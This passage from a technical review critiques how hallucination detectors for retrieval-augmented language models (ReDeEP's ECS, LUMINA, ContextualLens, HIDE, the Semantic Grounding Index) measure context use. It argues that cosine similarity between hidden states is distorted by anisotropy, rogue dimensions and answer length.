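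Sun and colleagues also examined questions that the model could already answer. They had Llama2-7B answer without documents and used GPT-4o to identify the questions it could answer correctly from memory. On these questions, its truthful responses with documents had a higher ECS and a lower PKS than hallucinated responses. They infer that the model uses the passage more effectively when it knows the answer. A simpler explanation is that ECS is higher whenever an answer agrees with the passage, wherever the answer came from. To help separate the two explanations, these truthful responses could be compared with truthful answers that the model could not have given from memory. Both groups agree with the passage, but the model needed the passage only for the second group.

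The mix of tasks also complicates the result. Summaries probably reuse more of the source's wording than answers to questions do, and hallucinations may be more common in some tasks than in others. ECS could then separate truthful from hallucinated responses partly because its scores differ between tasks. Computing the AUROC separately for each task would show how well ECS separates them within a task.

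### What the formula measures

The layer and head in the ECS formula only determine which context tokens are averaged. The vectors always come from the final layer. The scores for a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 30 therefore use the same answer vector and draw on the same pool of context vectors, and neither score isolates what the head added to the residual stream.

The averages are also likely to be very similar to each other. According to Chen and colleagues, contexts in the question-answering part of RAGTruth have a mean length of about 1,300 characters, or very roughly 325 tokens, so each head averages about 32 hidden states. Suppose every state is the sum of a component shared by the whole passage and an individual component of the same length, and all these components are at right angles to each other. Two states then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the averages of two sets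 of 32 states with no token in common have a cosine similarity of 0.97, because averaging shrinks the individual contributions and leaves the shared component unchanged.

This probably explains much of the near-uniform result across heads. If ECS is higher for truthful responses in one head, it should be higher in almost all the others too, so the 1,006 heads are closer to one observation than to 1,006 independent ones. The correlation with copying scores suggests the choice of tokens has some effect. A simple control would average a random 10% of the context tokens instead of the most attended 10%. If the AUROC stayed the same, ECS would be measuring similarity to the passage as a whole.

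In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, when they computed the chunk version of ECS on questions about financial reports. ECS was higher for truthful text in all 448 of the model's heads. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they found no correlation with copying scores, so they used all the heads and removed redundant scores through feature selection. This result counts against the explanation based on copying heads, although Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller than the Llama models, and the chunk version uses attention only to pair texts.

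Using the final layer raises another problem. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that used hidden states to represent a token's meaning, but the model uses its final-layer states to predict the next token. In "The last Sunday ferry from Harwick leaves at six", the final-layer state at "six" reflects what is likely to come next, such as a full stop. ECS should therefore be high when the model predicts similar continuations in the answer and the passage, as it does when the answer repeats the passage word for word.

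Even if ECS measures repetition, it can be useful, because repetition is often a good sign of support. It would still penalise an answer that paraphrases the passage, and an answer inferred from the by-law about the day of rest would probably score low even though the model used the by-law. ECS could also miss small errors. If an answer copies the ferry sentence but changes "six" to "seven", most of its tokens have the same continuations as in the original, and averaging over the response dilutes the effect of the wrong word.

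ECS also ignores how much attention the context receives. A head may give 95% of its attention to the question and only 5% to the passage, but the formula still selects the top 10% of the context tokens and counts them equally. Suppose the formula selects two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and attention weights of 0.30 and 0.01, respectively. If the answer's state is (1, 0), ECS is 0.71. Weighting the average by attention would raise the cosine to more than 0.99, which better reflects what the head attended to. But even the weighted version would give the same result if both weights were ten times smaller, because cosine does not depend on a vector's length.

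Selecting the top 10% of tokens is less meaningful in long contexts. Sun and colleagues chose 10% to cover the few tokens that usually receive most of the attention. But contexts in TRIVIA+, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built, are up to 94,000 characters long, which is over 20,000 tokens. The top 10% would then contain more than 2,000 tokens, although the answer might depend on a single sentence.

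### Replacing the cosine

If cosine similarity is essential to ReDeEP's success, replacing it should make the detector worse. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaced it with a measure based on semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to the same question vary widely in meaning. Computing semantic entropy normally requires sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, so Wang trained probes to estimate it from single hidden states. The new context score is the difference, in standard deviations, between the estimate for the answer token and the average estimate for the attended context tokens. Wang also replaced PKS with the difference in estimated entropy before and after a feed-forward layer.

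Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10%, but the gains in AUROC over ReDeEP were small. They ranged from zero for a Llama 3 model to 0.023 for Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth, and from 0.001 to 0.025 on HalluRAG, another question-answering dataset. The new context score was more useful on its own than the new parametric score in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, as ECS was in most of Sun and colleagues' tests.

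The cosine is therefore not essential for this level of performance. This doesn't show that it is useless, because the probes provide a strong signal of their own. Semantic entropy probes, which measure the model's uncertainty without any comparison to the context, already had an AUROC of 0.752 on RAGTruth with the Llama 3 model. The two context-based methods scored about 0.03 higher, with 0.782 for Wang's full method and 0.783 for ReDeEP.

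### Citations as a harder test

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tested ECS and PKS on the related problem of detecting citations to documents that do not support the claim. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each claim. A larger Llama model judged whether the cited document supported the claim, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human assessors' judgments. The researchers took their measurements at the source number.

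ECS and PKS together had AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.668 for the 3B model and between 0.536 and 0.613 for the 8B model, depending on the classifier that combined them. For the 8B model, length-normalised entropy, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, had a higher AUROC than any of these combinations, at 0.671. One likely reason is that the final-layer state was measured at the "1" in "[Source: 1]", where it is mainly used to predict the closing bracket and so may have little in common with the content of the document.

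Dassen and colleagues argue that some of the weak performance arises because ECS covers the entire prompt, including the instructions and the question, which adds noise. This criticism does not fit the formula that Sun and colleagues published, which selects only among the tokens of the retrieved context, but it may apply to particular implementations. Dassen and colleagues' own context score uses only the source documents and weights each token by attention. It still compares final-layer states, and it ignores the total amount of attention for the reason given above.

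In the 3B model, the revised score was higher for correct citations with all three classifiers. In the 8B model, it was higher with one classifier, lower with another and not clearly different with the third. Each classifier had its own set of features derived from the same scores, so the direction of the effect depended on how the researchers summarised the scores across heads and layers.

Dassen and colleagues' results on feed-forward layers challenge ReDeEP's explanation more directly. They measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and found that it was greater for correct citations in both models. They suggest that parametric knowledge can confirm the content of the passage, so a strong contribution from memory does not necessarily indicate hallucination. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the length of this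 vector is not the same as PKS and a source number is an unusual token. But the results on citations make it hard to treat activity in the feed-forward layers as a sign that the model is not using the passage.

The complete method of Dassen and colleagues had AUROCs of up to 0.737. It uses the revised context score, the size of the feed-forward updates, the attention paid to the first token of the prompt, and the cosine similarity between what the attention and feed-forward layers add. There were only 93 incorrect citations for the 3B model and 107 for the 8B model, so moderate differences between methods are uncertain.

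### A comparison with random documents

Sun and colleagues show that ECS is related to hallucination, but they do not show that it measures how much a model uses the context. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) make this criticism in *LUMINA* and propose a score based on changing the context. They compute the model's distribution over the next answer token twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, keeping the question and the earlier answer tokens the same. A large difference between the two distributions indicates that the documents matter for that token.

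Their distance measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, takes into account that some words are similar to each other. With their default settings, it simplifies to

context score = ½ ‖m_P − m_Q‖²

where m_P is the average of all the vocabulary vectors, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its probability with the retrieved documents, and m_Q is the same average with random documents. The formula still relies on the angles between word vectors, but only to compare two predictions. It does not assume that a model has used a passage if its hidden state is close to that passage.

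Yeh and colleagues checked whether the score behaves as a measure of context use should. In all four models they tested, it was higher with retrieved documents than without any, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. Both tests are fairly easy to pass, and with more than 65,000 tokens even small differences would be statistically significant. The first test can't be applied to ECS, because without a passage there are no context tokens to compare.

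LUMINA combines this context score with a measure of how late in the network the logit lens prediction comes to match the final one, which the researchers interpret as reliance on internal knowledge. The table shows the AUROC for detecting hallucinations, with length-normalised entropy as a simple alternative.

| Dataset | Model | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
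| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-7B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-13B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

ReDeEP performs reasonably well on RAGTruth, but on HalluRAG it does worse than entropy with all three models. A better measure of context use therefore does not fully explain the large gap between ReDeEP and LUMINA on HalluRAG. Yeh and colleagues attribute part of ReDeEP's weakness to its selected heads and layers, which need tuning for each model and dataset.

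The table also implies that ReDeEP's advantage over simple uncertainty measures is probably smaller than its own paper suggests. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.5912 on RAGTruth for length-normalised entropy with both Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, while Yeh and colleagues reported 0.70 and 0.77. Several other uncertainty measures in Sun and colleagues' results also have identical values for the two models, which looks like a copying error.

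LUMINA's higher AUROC on most of these tests does not prove that its context score better measures how much the model uses the context, because the labels record whether the context supports a response, not whether the model relied on it. Random documents may also change the output for other reasons. *In RAG We Trust?* reports an experiment in which off-topic passages led a model to decline every question. And because the earlier answer tokens stay the same, the model may be able to predict the rest of a sentence from its beginning, even if that beginning came from the retrieved documents.

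### Scores from a model that did not write the answer

Some of these detectors work when the scores come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on ECS and PKS from Qwen3-0.6B, and applied it to that model's answers and to answers from GPT-4.1 mini, whose internal states are not public. The classifier's F1 score was 74.7% on Qwen's answers and 75.4% on GPT-4.1 mini's. GPT-5, asked to judge the same responses directly, scored 84.4% and 76.9%.

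The classifier's results are less impressive than they look, because flagging every response would give an F1 score of 67% if half of the responses contained hallucinations. More than a third of the responses the classifier flagged were faithful. The labels came from an automatic detector, and Tan and colleagues kept a response only if at least one of two language models agreed with its label. This cut the dataset from 3,000 examples to 1,852 and probably removed many of the difficult ones.

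They argue that the method should work with any model, since a response based on a passage should rely more on the passage than on parametric knowledge. But Qwen's attention weights and hidden states cannot show whether GPT-4.1 mini took an answer from the passage or from memory. If GPT-4.1 mini had produced the same words from memory, Qwen would process the same text and produce the same scores. The classifier can only detect how well the passage supports these answers.

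Yeh and colleagues also found that the scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the response. On responses from Llama3-8B, LUMINA did about as well or better when Llama2-7B was the scoring model instead of Llama3-8B. This is convenient for checking commercial systems, but it means that good detection results are not evidence about how the original model arrived at its answer, even when the score is designed to measure use of the context.

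## The case for comparing the answer with the source directly

Some measures compare the answer with the source directly, either to find the part that matches best or to get one score for the whole text. They don't need the sorted word lists of CAS or the attention weights of ECS.

### Matching an answer to a place in the source

When a model answers a question about a document, it often copies much of its answer verbatim from the document and joins the copied passages with what Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, call "glue text". They proposed that the model's hidden states encode where the copied text came from. Their method averages the intermediate-layer states of the tokens in a span of the answer, does the same for spans of the document, and uses cosine similarity to find the best-matching document span.

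A text search would find most verbatim copies without any hidden states. Hidden states become useful when the same word occurs more than once. Suppose a leaflet lists the last Sunday ferry at six and a child's ticket at six pounds. A search for "six" finds both. But attention mixes the surrounding words into each hidden state, so the "six" in an answer about departure times should be closer to the first "six" than to the second.

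Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, extended the idea to models that answer questions about images. These models divide the picture into patches and process a vector for each patch along with the text. The group's method, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the k answer tokens at one layer, T, and compares the average with every patch p at a layer I:

a = (1/k) Σ_i h_T(t_i)

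score = max_j cos(a, h_I(p_j))

The score is high when at least one image patch resembles the answer, and a low score is a sign that the answer may be a hallucination. The answer and image vectors can come from different layers. In InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, using layer 27 for the answer and layer 13 for the image was one of the two best combinations for every type of question. Comparing vectors from such distant layers is reasonable only because all layers add to the same running total.

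An earlier method by Jiang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each patch and checked whether the answer word had a high probability at any of them. This works well for objects, but the unembedding has only one vector for "brown", whatever object it describes. If the model wrongly says that a doll is brown, a brown pillow elsewhere in the picture is enough to confirm the answer. The logit lens also handles answers of several tokens badly, such as a street name on a sign, because no single vocabulary vector represents them. Comparing hidden states from the middle layers avoids both problems, at least in principle. In one example in *Beyond Logit Lens*, "brown" is the answer to separate questions about a doll and a pillow, and the patches that match best depend on which object the question is about.

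Phukan and colleagues tested ContextualLens on seven types of question from HQH, a hallucination benchmark. They used 250 questions of each type to choose the layers and another 250 for the test. They report mean average precision, which is high when a detector ranks the positive cases first. Random guessing scores about the share of positive cases, which is high here and varies between question types. In the table, "probability" is the highest probability the model gave to any token of its answer.

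| Question type | Qwen2-VL: chance | Qwen2-VL: logit lens | Qwen2-VL: probability | Qwen2-VL: ContextualLens | InternLM: probability | InternLM: ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.623 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.946 | 0.885 |
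| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.835 | 0.811 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Reading text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.772 |

ContextualLens beat the logit lens in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and question type, which supports the argument for contextual vectors. Its advantage over the model's own probabilities is less certain. With Qwen2-VL-7B it scored higher on six of the seven question types, but with InternLM it was clearly ahead only on comparisons. The probability baseline is also easy to beat, because one confident token can hide a doubtful one.

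Tuning the choice of layers also gave ContextualLens some advantage, because the logit lens baseline had no comparable tuning. To check this, Phukan and colleagues chose InternLM's layers for each question type using only the other six types. Most scores barely changed, but the score for reading text fell from 0.772 to 0.744, close to the chance level of 0.740.

The most instructive failure is on counting questions. For a question about how many people were in a picture, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892, and the method highlighted similar patches for both. Phukan and colleagues explain that visual elements have little semantic overlap with numbers. No patch shows "three", because the number is a property of the whole picture. The by-law about the day of rest poses a similar problem.

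The same cosine can also help a reader find the part of the image to check. One version of the method scores each patch by its highest cosine across all layers and plots the scores as a heat map. Another averages the patches inside every possible rectangle and returns the rectangle whose average is closest to the answer. Irrelevant patches pull this average away from the answer, so the best rectangle tends to contain few of them. On two datasets with human-marked evidence, TextVQA-X (3,620 questions about text in images) and VizWiz-G (1,131 questions from people with visual impairments), the rectangles were often more precise than any cut-off on the heat map, but they missed more of the evidence. For example, if the answer is "brown" and the annotators marked a whole doll, the rectangle may cover only a small brown part of it.

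Some of the matches link phrases that are related in meaning but share no wording. The method links an English translation to the Chinese phrase on a direction board, and "made out to" to the word "PAY" on a cheque, which a text search could not do. These are selected examples, but they are the best reason to think that the cosine between an answer and its source can reflect meaning.

### Dependence instead of direction

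Cosine similarity can measure grounding only if related hidden states point in similar directions, and they may not. If a model rotated every input state by 90 degrees before using it in the answer, each output state would be completely determined by an input state, but the cosine between them would be 0.

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) avoid this assumption in *HIDE and Seek* by using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistical test of whether two sets of paired measurements are related. HSIC measures how similar the input states are to each other and how similar the output states are to each other, then checks whether the two patterns match, without comparing any input state directly with an output state. HSIC is high when input states that are close together tend to be paired with output states that are close together. Rotating all the output states by 90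 degrees doesn't change the result, because the distances between them stay the same.

The similarity between two states of the same kind is a kernel, usually

k(x, x') = exp(−γ ‖x − x'‖²)

which is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. With n pairs, the kernel values for the inputs form an n × n matrix K_X, those for the outputs form K_Y, and a standard estimate is

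HSIC = Tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

Here, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H subtracts row and column averages to remove any similarity shared by all the states. With this kernel, the true HSIC is zero exactly when the two sets are statistically independent, which is not guaranteed for cosine similarity.

Suppose there are four pairs of input and output states. The first two input states are practically identical, the last two are as well, and the two groups are far apart. If the output states fall into the same groups, HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the second and third outputs then swap places, HSIC falls to 0, even though the states themselves are the same and only their pairing has changed.

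An answer and its prompt have no natural pairing of this kind. HIDE, the detection method that Chatterjee and colleagues built on HSIC, uses a keyword tool to select up to 20 tokens from the prompt and, separately, the same number from the answer, then pairs them by rank. When Llama-3-8B answered "The University of California, Los Angeles" to a question about the college of a sports team, HIDE paired "rivalry" with "Angeles" and "Pac" with "The". It's hard to see why the states of these words should depend on each other, even in a perfectly grounded answer.

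The detection results are nevertheless good. Chatterjee and colleagues tested HIDE on six models from 3 to 9 billion parameters, using four question sets, two with a passage and two with only a question. They took hidden states from the middle layer and treated a low score as a sign of hallucination. When an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, HIDE's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, and 0.58 to 0.78 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.44 to 0.53 on SQuAD and 0.53 to 0.60 on RACE. HIDE also matched or beat EigenScore on SQuAD for all six models, although EigenScore needs several sampled answers and HIDE needs one.

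### A problem with answer length

These results may have little to do with dependence. The usual unbiased version of HSIC needs at least four pairs, and many answers are shorter than that. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore replaced terms such as n − 1 and n − 3 in its denominators with n. This looks harmless, but it matters a great deal when the kernel values are all close to 1. In that case the unbiased estimator is 0, as it should be, because the states show no pattern to compare. The modified version instead comes to

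(n − 1) / n²

which depends only on the number of selected tokens. The paper doesn't contain this calculation, but its appendix gives six example answers with their tokens and scores, so the formula is easy to check.

| Selected tokens | Reported HIDE score | (n − 1) / n² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 14 (two examples) | 0.066, 0.066 | 0.066 |
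| 19 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

In all six examples, answer length alone explains the score almost exactly. The two 14-token answers have the same score, although one is about a television series and the other about the Chipmunks. With the average threshold of 0.12 that Chatterjee and colleagues suggest, the formula would flag every answer with eight or more selected tokens, as well as single-token answers, which always score 0. Their error analysis includes one single-token answer, "Greece", which was correct.

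Six examples are too few to show what happened across thousands of questions, but other results in the paper fit the same explanation. HIDE scores ranged from 0 to 0.25, which is also the range of the formula. Performance hardly depended on the layer or on how the tokens were selected. When Chatterjee and colleagues used the standard estimate with H, the largest score was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹. They considered such tiny values impractical for setting a threshold. A simpler reading is that almost all the kernel values were equal, which would make the standard estimate close to zero. Tiny values can still rank answers, but in the paper's comparison they ranked them less well than the modified version did.

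Answer length could easily predict errors in these datasets, because the reference answers are usually short and all the measures of correctness compare the output with the reference. A model that writes a full sentence, or keeps generating after it has answered, will often fail an exact match. An AUROC for answer length alone would show how much HIDE adds. A larger γ would spread out the kernel values and give the criterion differences to measure, but detection became much worse when γ reached 0.1.

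The argument for dropping the assumption about direction is still sound, and it doesn't depend on HIDE's particular choices. A better test would need pairs of related tokens, such as an output token and the context token it came from. Phukan and colleagues use cosine similarity to find such pairs.

### Angles between whole texts

The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) reduces the question, the context and the response to one vector each. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, defines it as the angle between the response r and the question q, divided by the angle between the response and the context c:

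SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c), where θ(a, b) = arccos(cos(a, b))

The vectors come from a text encoder, a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. This is an advantage over hidden states, because language models aren't trained to make the cosine between their middle-layer states meaningful. SGI also works with commercial models whose internals are not public because, unlike the faster version of ReDeEP, it needs only the three texts.

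Suppose the question about the Sunday ferry and the passage are 70° apart. The response "It leaves at six, the last Sunday sailing from Harwick" is 60° from the question and 40° from the passage, so its SGI is 60/40 = 1.5. Another response, "The last one on Sunday leaves at the usual time", mostly repeats the question. It is 30° from the question and 50° from the passage, so its SGI is 30/50 = 0.6. Marin uses the term "semantic laziness" for responses that stay near the question instead of moving towards the context.

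Unlike cosine similarity, angles obey the triangle inequality, so SGI must lie between |θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) − 1| and θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) + 1. If the question and passage are only 10° apart and the response is 40° from the passage, SGI has to be between 0.75 and 1.25, whatever the response contains. Marin therefore predicted that SGI would work best when the question and passage are far apart. On 5,000 examples from HaluEval, a dataset of questions with passages and generated hallucinations, the AUROC rose from 0.721 for the third of examples with the smallest angle between question and passage to 0.832 for the third with the largest.

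Over the whole sample, the AUROC ranged from 0.776 to 0.824 across five encoders. Valid responses had an average SGI of 1.19, and hallucinated ones 0.91. The encoders' scores correlated with each other at 0.85 on average, which Marin takes as evidence that SGI measures a property of the text and not of one encoder. This is a fair inference, but we can't tell from a property of the text whether the model took its answer from the passage or from memory. Marin suggests that models stay close to the question when they are unsure how to use the context, but calls this speculative and did not measure the models' uncertainty.

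A high SGI is also weak evidence that a response is valid. About 65% of responses in the top tenth by SGI were hallucinations, compared with nearly 100% in the bottom tenth, so SGI is better at finding bad answers than at confirming good ones. These rates would be lower in most real systems, because the sample evidently contained many more hallucinations than valid responses.

The passage also contributes little to how well SGI separates valid from hallucinated responses. Marin measured this separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Across five encoders, d was 0.92 to 1.28 for SGI, 1.39 to 1.62 for the angle to the question alone, and 0.38 to 0.45 for the angle to the context alone. The angle to the question, which ignores the passage, therefore separated the two groups better than SGI with every encoder.

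Dividing by the angle to the context may even have weakened SGI. Both separate effects are positive. If they use the same sign convention, valid responses were slightly further from the passage than hallucinated ones, which lowers the valid responses' SGI. This could happen if valid answers were often just a name or a date, while hallucinations were sentences that reused words from the question and the passage. But SGI separated the groups even among responses of similar length, with an AUROC from 0.771 for the shortest third to 0.893 for the longest, so length can't be the full explanation.

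The hallucinations in HaluEval are also artificial, and Marin warns that natural ones may look different. Chen and colleagues found such a difference when they tested a trained classifier on both kinds.

SGI did not distinguish true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC on 800 answers was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. An encoder places the claim that the Sun's distance causes the seasons close to the claim that the Earth's tilt causes them, because both are about the same topic. Marin concludes that SGI measures whether a response engages with a topic, not whether it is accurate. He recommends combining it with a model that checks for contradictions.

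### Where an answer could have come from

ContextualLens, HIDE and SGI measure the relationship between an answer and its source after the answer has been generated. At best, this shows where the answer could have come from. The model may not have used the source, just as a student may never have opened a book that a plagiarism checker matches to their essay.

Phukan and colleagues compare their rectangles with regions that annotators marked as evidence, so a rectangle is right if it covers the evidence, even if the model guessed the answer from the question. This is the correct standard for a reader who wants to verify an answer. HIDE doesn't try to distinguish answers grounded in the context from those grounded in parametric knowledge, because Chatterjee and colleagues expect input and output states to remain dependent in both cases.

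*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines *context attribution* more strictly, as the task of understanding how a model uses different pieces of information from the context. If two leaflets contain the same sentence about the ferry time and the model takes the time from only one of them, that leaflet should get the credit. A similarity measure would probably score both leaflets about the same, and an outside encoder certainly would if their texts were identical.

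Showing where the answer came from takes an additional step. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents a method called MIRAGE, which first compares the model's predictions with and without the context to find the answer tokens that are sensitive to it. It then looks for the documents that contributed to those tokens. If the context hardly affected the prediction of "six", MIRAGE would not select the word in the first stage, however closely it matched the leaflet.

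*MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which uses attention to locate evidence in long documents with text and images, takes a similar precaution when choosing its attention heads. Ranking heads by the share of attention they give to the evidence takes only one model run per example, but the paper calls this correlational. The method therefore replaces the evidence with material of the same size from another document, runs the model again and selects the heads whose attention to that region falls most. This intervenes on the input but measures only the change in attention, so the answer might have stayed the same.

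## The case that cosine values reflect vector geometry more than shared meaning

In many language models, unrelated vectors don't usually have a cosine near 0, so a cosine near 1 is not necessarily good evidence that a hidden state and a context item have something in common. Sceptics argue that the cosine depends heavily on how a model happens to arrange its vectors, and that researchers can mistake this arrangement for shared meaning.

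### A direction that all hidden states share

The best-known problem is anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in a common direction whatever the text is about. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two states with unrelated individual parts could then be

x = (3, 1, 0) and y = (3, 0, 1)

Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 9/10. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If the individual parts have a cosine of r with each other, the full states have a cosine of

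(9 + r) / 10

Every possible relationship between the individual parts, from opposite to identical, therefore falls between 0.8 and 1.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this effect in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He ran them on sentences in which the same words appeared in different contexts and computed the average cosine between randomly chosen words at each layer. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. To correct for this, he subtracted each layer's average from his other measurements. Words in the same sentence were then no more similar to each other in GPT-2 than random words were. This raises doubts about ECS, the cosine between an answer token and the context tokens that receive the most attention, because the answer token and those context tokens usually aren't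 in the same sentence. But GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the models on which Sun and colleagues tested ECS.

Many recent models also have high average cosines between random hidden states. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages of 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B and 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports averages of 0.74 to 0.97 across the layers of CodeLlama and 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

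Other measurements are much lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token states from different prompts, excluding the final layer, and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in Pythia. Averaging may explain part of the gap. Diera and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens in each program before comparing programs, which makes the vectors more alike, as the averaging in ECS does. If single states have a cosine of 0.2 and are otherwise unrelated, averages of 100 states have a cosine of about 0.96. A baseline from one paper may therefore be badly wrong for another, even if both use the same model.

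### What the shared direction does to ECS and CAS

ECS compares the average of many context states with a single answer state. With the lengths from the example above and 32 selected context tokens, an answer token unrelated to all of them has an ECS of 0.947. If its individual part is identical to that of one context token, ECS rises only to 0.950. Without the shared part, ECS would be 0 for the unrelated token and 0.18 for the matching one.

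A narrow range of scores doesn't affect AUROC if the shared part raises them all equally, because AUROC depends only on their order. The shared part becomes a problem when its size varies between the things a researcher compares, such as layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that cosines between words in Llama models jump in the second layer, fall again, stay fairly stable in the middle layers and then rise towards the last ones. A graph of similarity to the context could have the same shape even if the model's use of the context didn't change between layers.

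CAS is the share of absolute cosine that falls on words fitting the context. Cosines between random pairs of hidden states are only indirect evidence about it, because CAS compares a hidden state with unembedding vectors. A direction shared by the hidden states affects CAS only if the unembedding vectors also tend to point towards or away from it, and the model's predictions don't determine whether they do. Adding the same vector v to every unembedding vector adds h · v to every logit, where h is the hidden state. This changes the cosines but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

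A shared direction that raises all the cosines moves CAS towards the proportion of fitting words. In the river example, the fitting words had cosines of 0.12 and 0.08, and the competing words had cosines of 0.03 and 0.02. Raising all four by 0.2 lowers CAS from 0.80 to 0.57, and raising them by 0.8 lowers it to 0.52. With equal numbers of fitting and competing words, a strong shared direction could therefore lower CAS below the inversion threshold of 0.8 on almost any prompt.

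### A few large coordinates

Sometimes a handful of coordinates determine almost the whole cosine. Take three states:

a = (10, 2, 1), b = (10, −2, −1), c = (1, 2, 1)

The cosine is 0.90 between a and b but only 0.60 between a and c, because 10 is much larger than the other numbers. Without the first coordinate, a and b point in opposite directions and a and c are identical.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer, this coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about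 −0.08.

A coordinate with the same large value in every state would only add a constant. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the large coordinates and recomputed the cosines, to test whether those coordinates changed which pairs looked similar. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines without the largest coordinate explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines without three coordinates explained 23%.

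They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little effect on the output, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Many of these coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. This is the paper's most damaging result for measuring context use, because a cosine can mostly reflect coordinates that barely affect the model's predictions.

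Holmström and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can have a related problem. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer where measured overlap between languages peaked. These directions don't have to line up with single coordinates, but they dominate a similarity measure in the same way. OPT-6.7B also had an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs, yet it needed 3,477 directions to reach 98%. A high average cosine therefore doesn't show whether a few directions also control the differences between pairs.

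### Cosines that training does not determine

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make the more fundamental objection that training can leave the cosine undetermined. They studied linear recommender models, which predict what users will like from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged. It also leaves one of the two training objectives they examined unchanged, so that objective does not favor either version. But the change moves two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. In one special case, a particular choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

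The other objective penalises large user and item vectors separately, which determines their scaling. Steck and colleagues note that the resulting cosines are unique but need not be the best measure of meaning. They expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, but they tested only linear ones.

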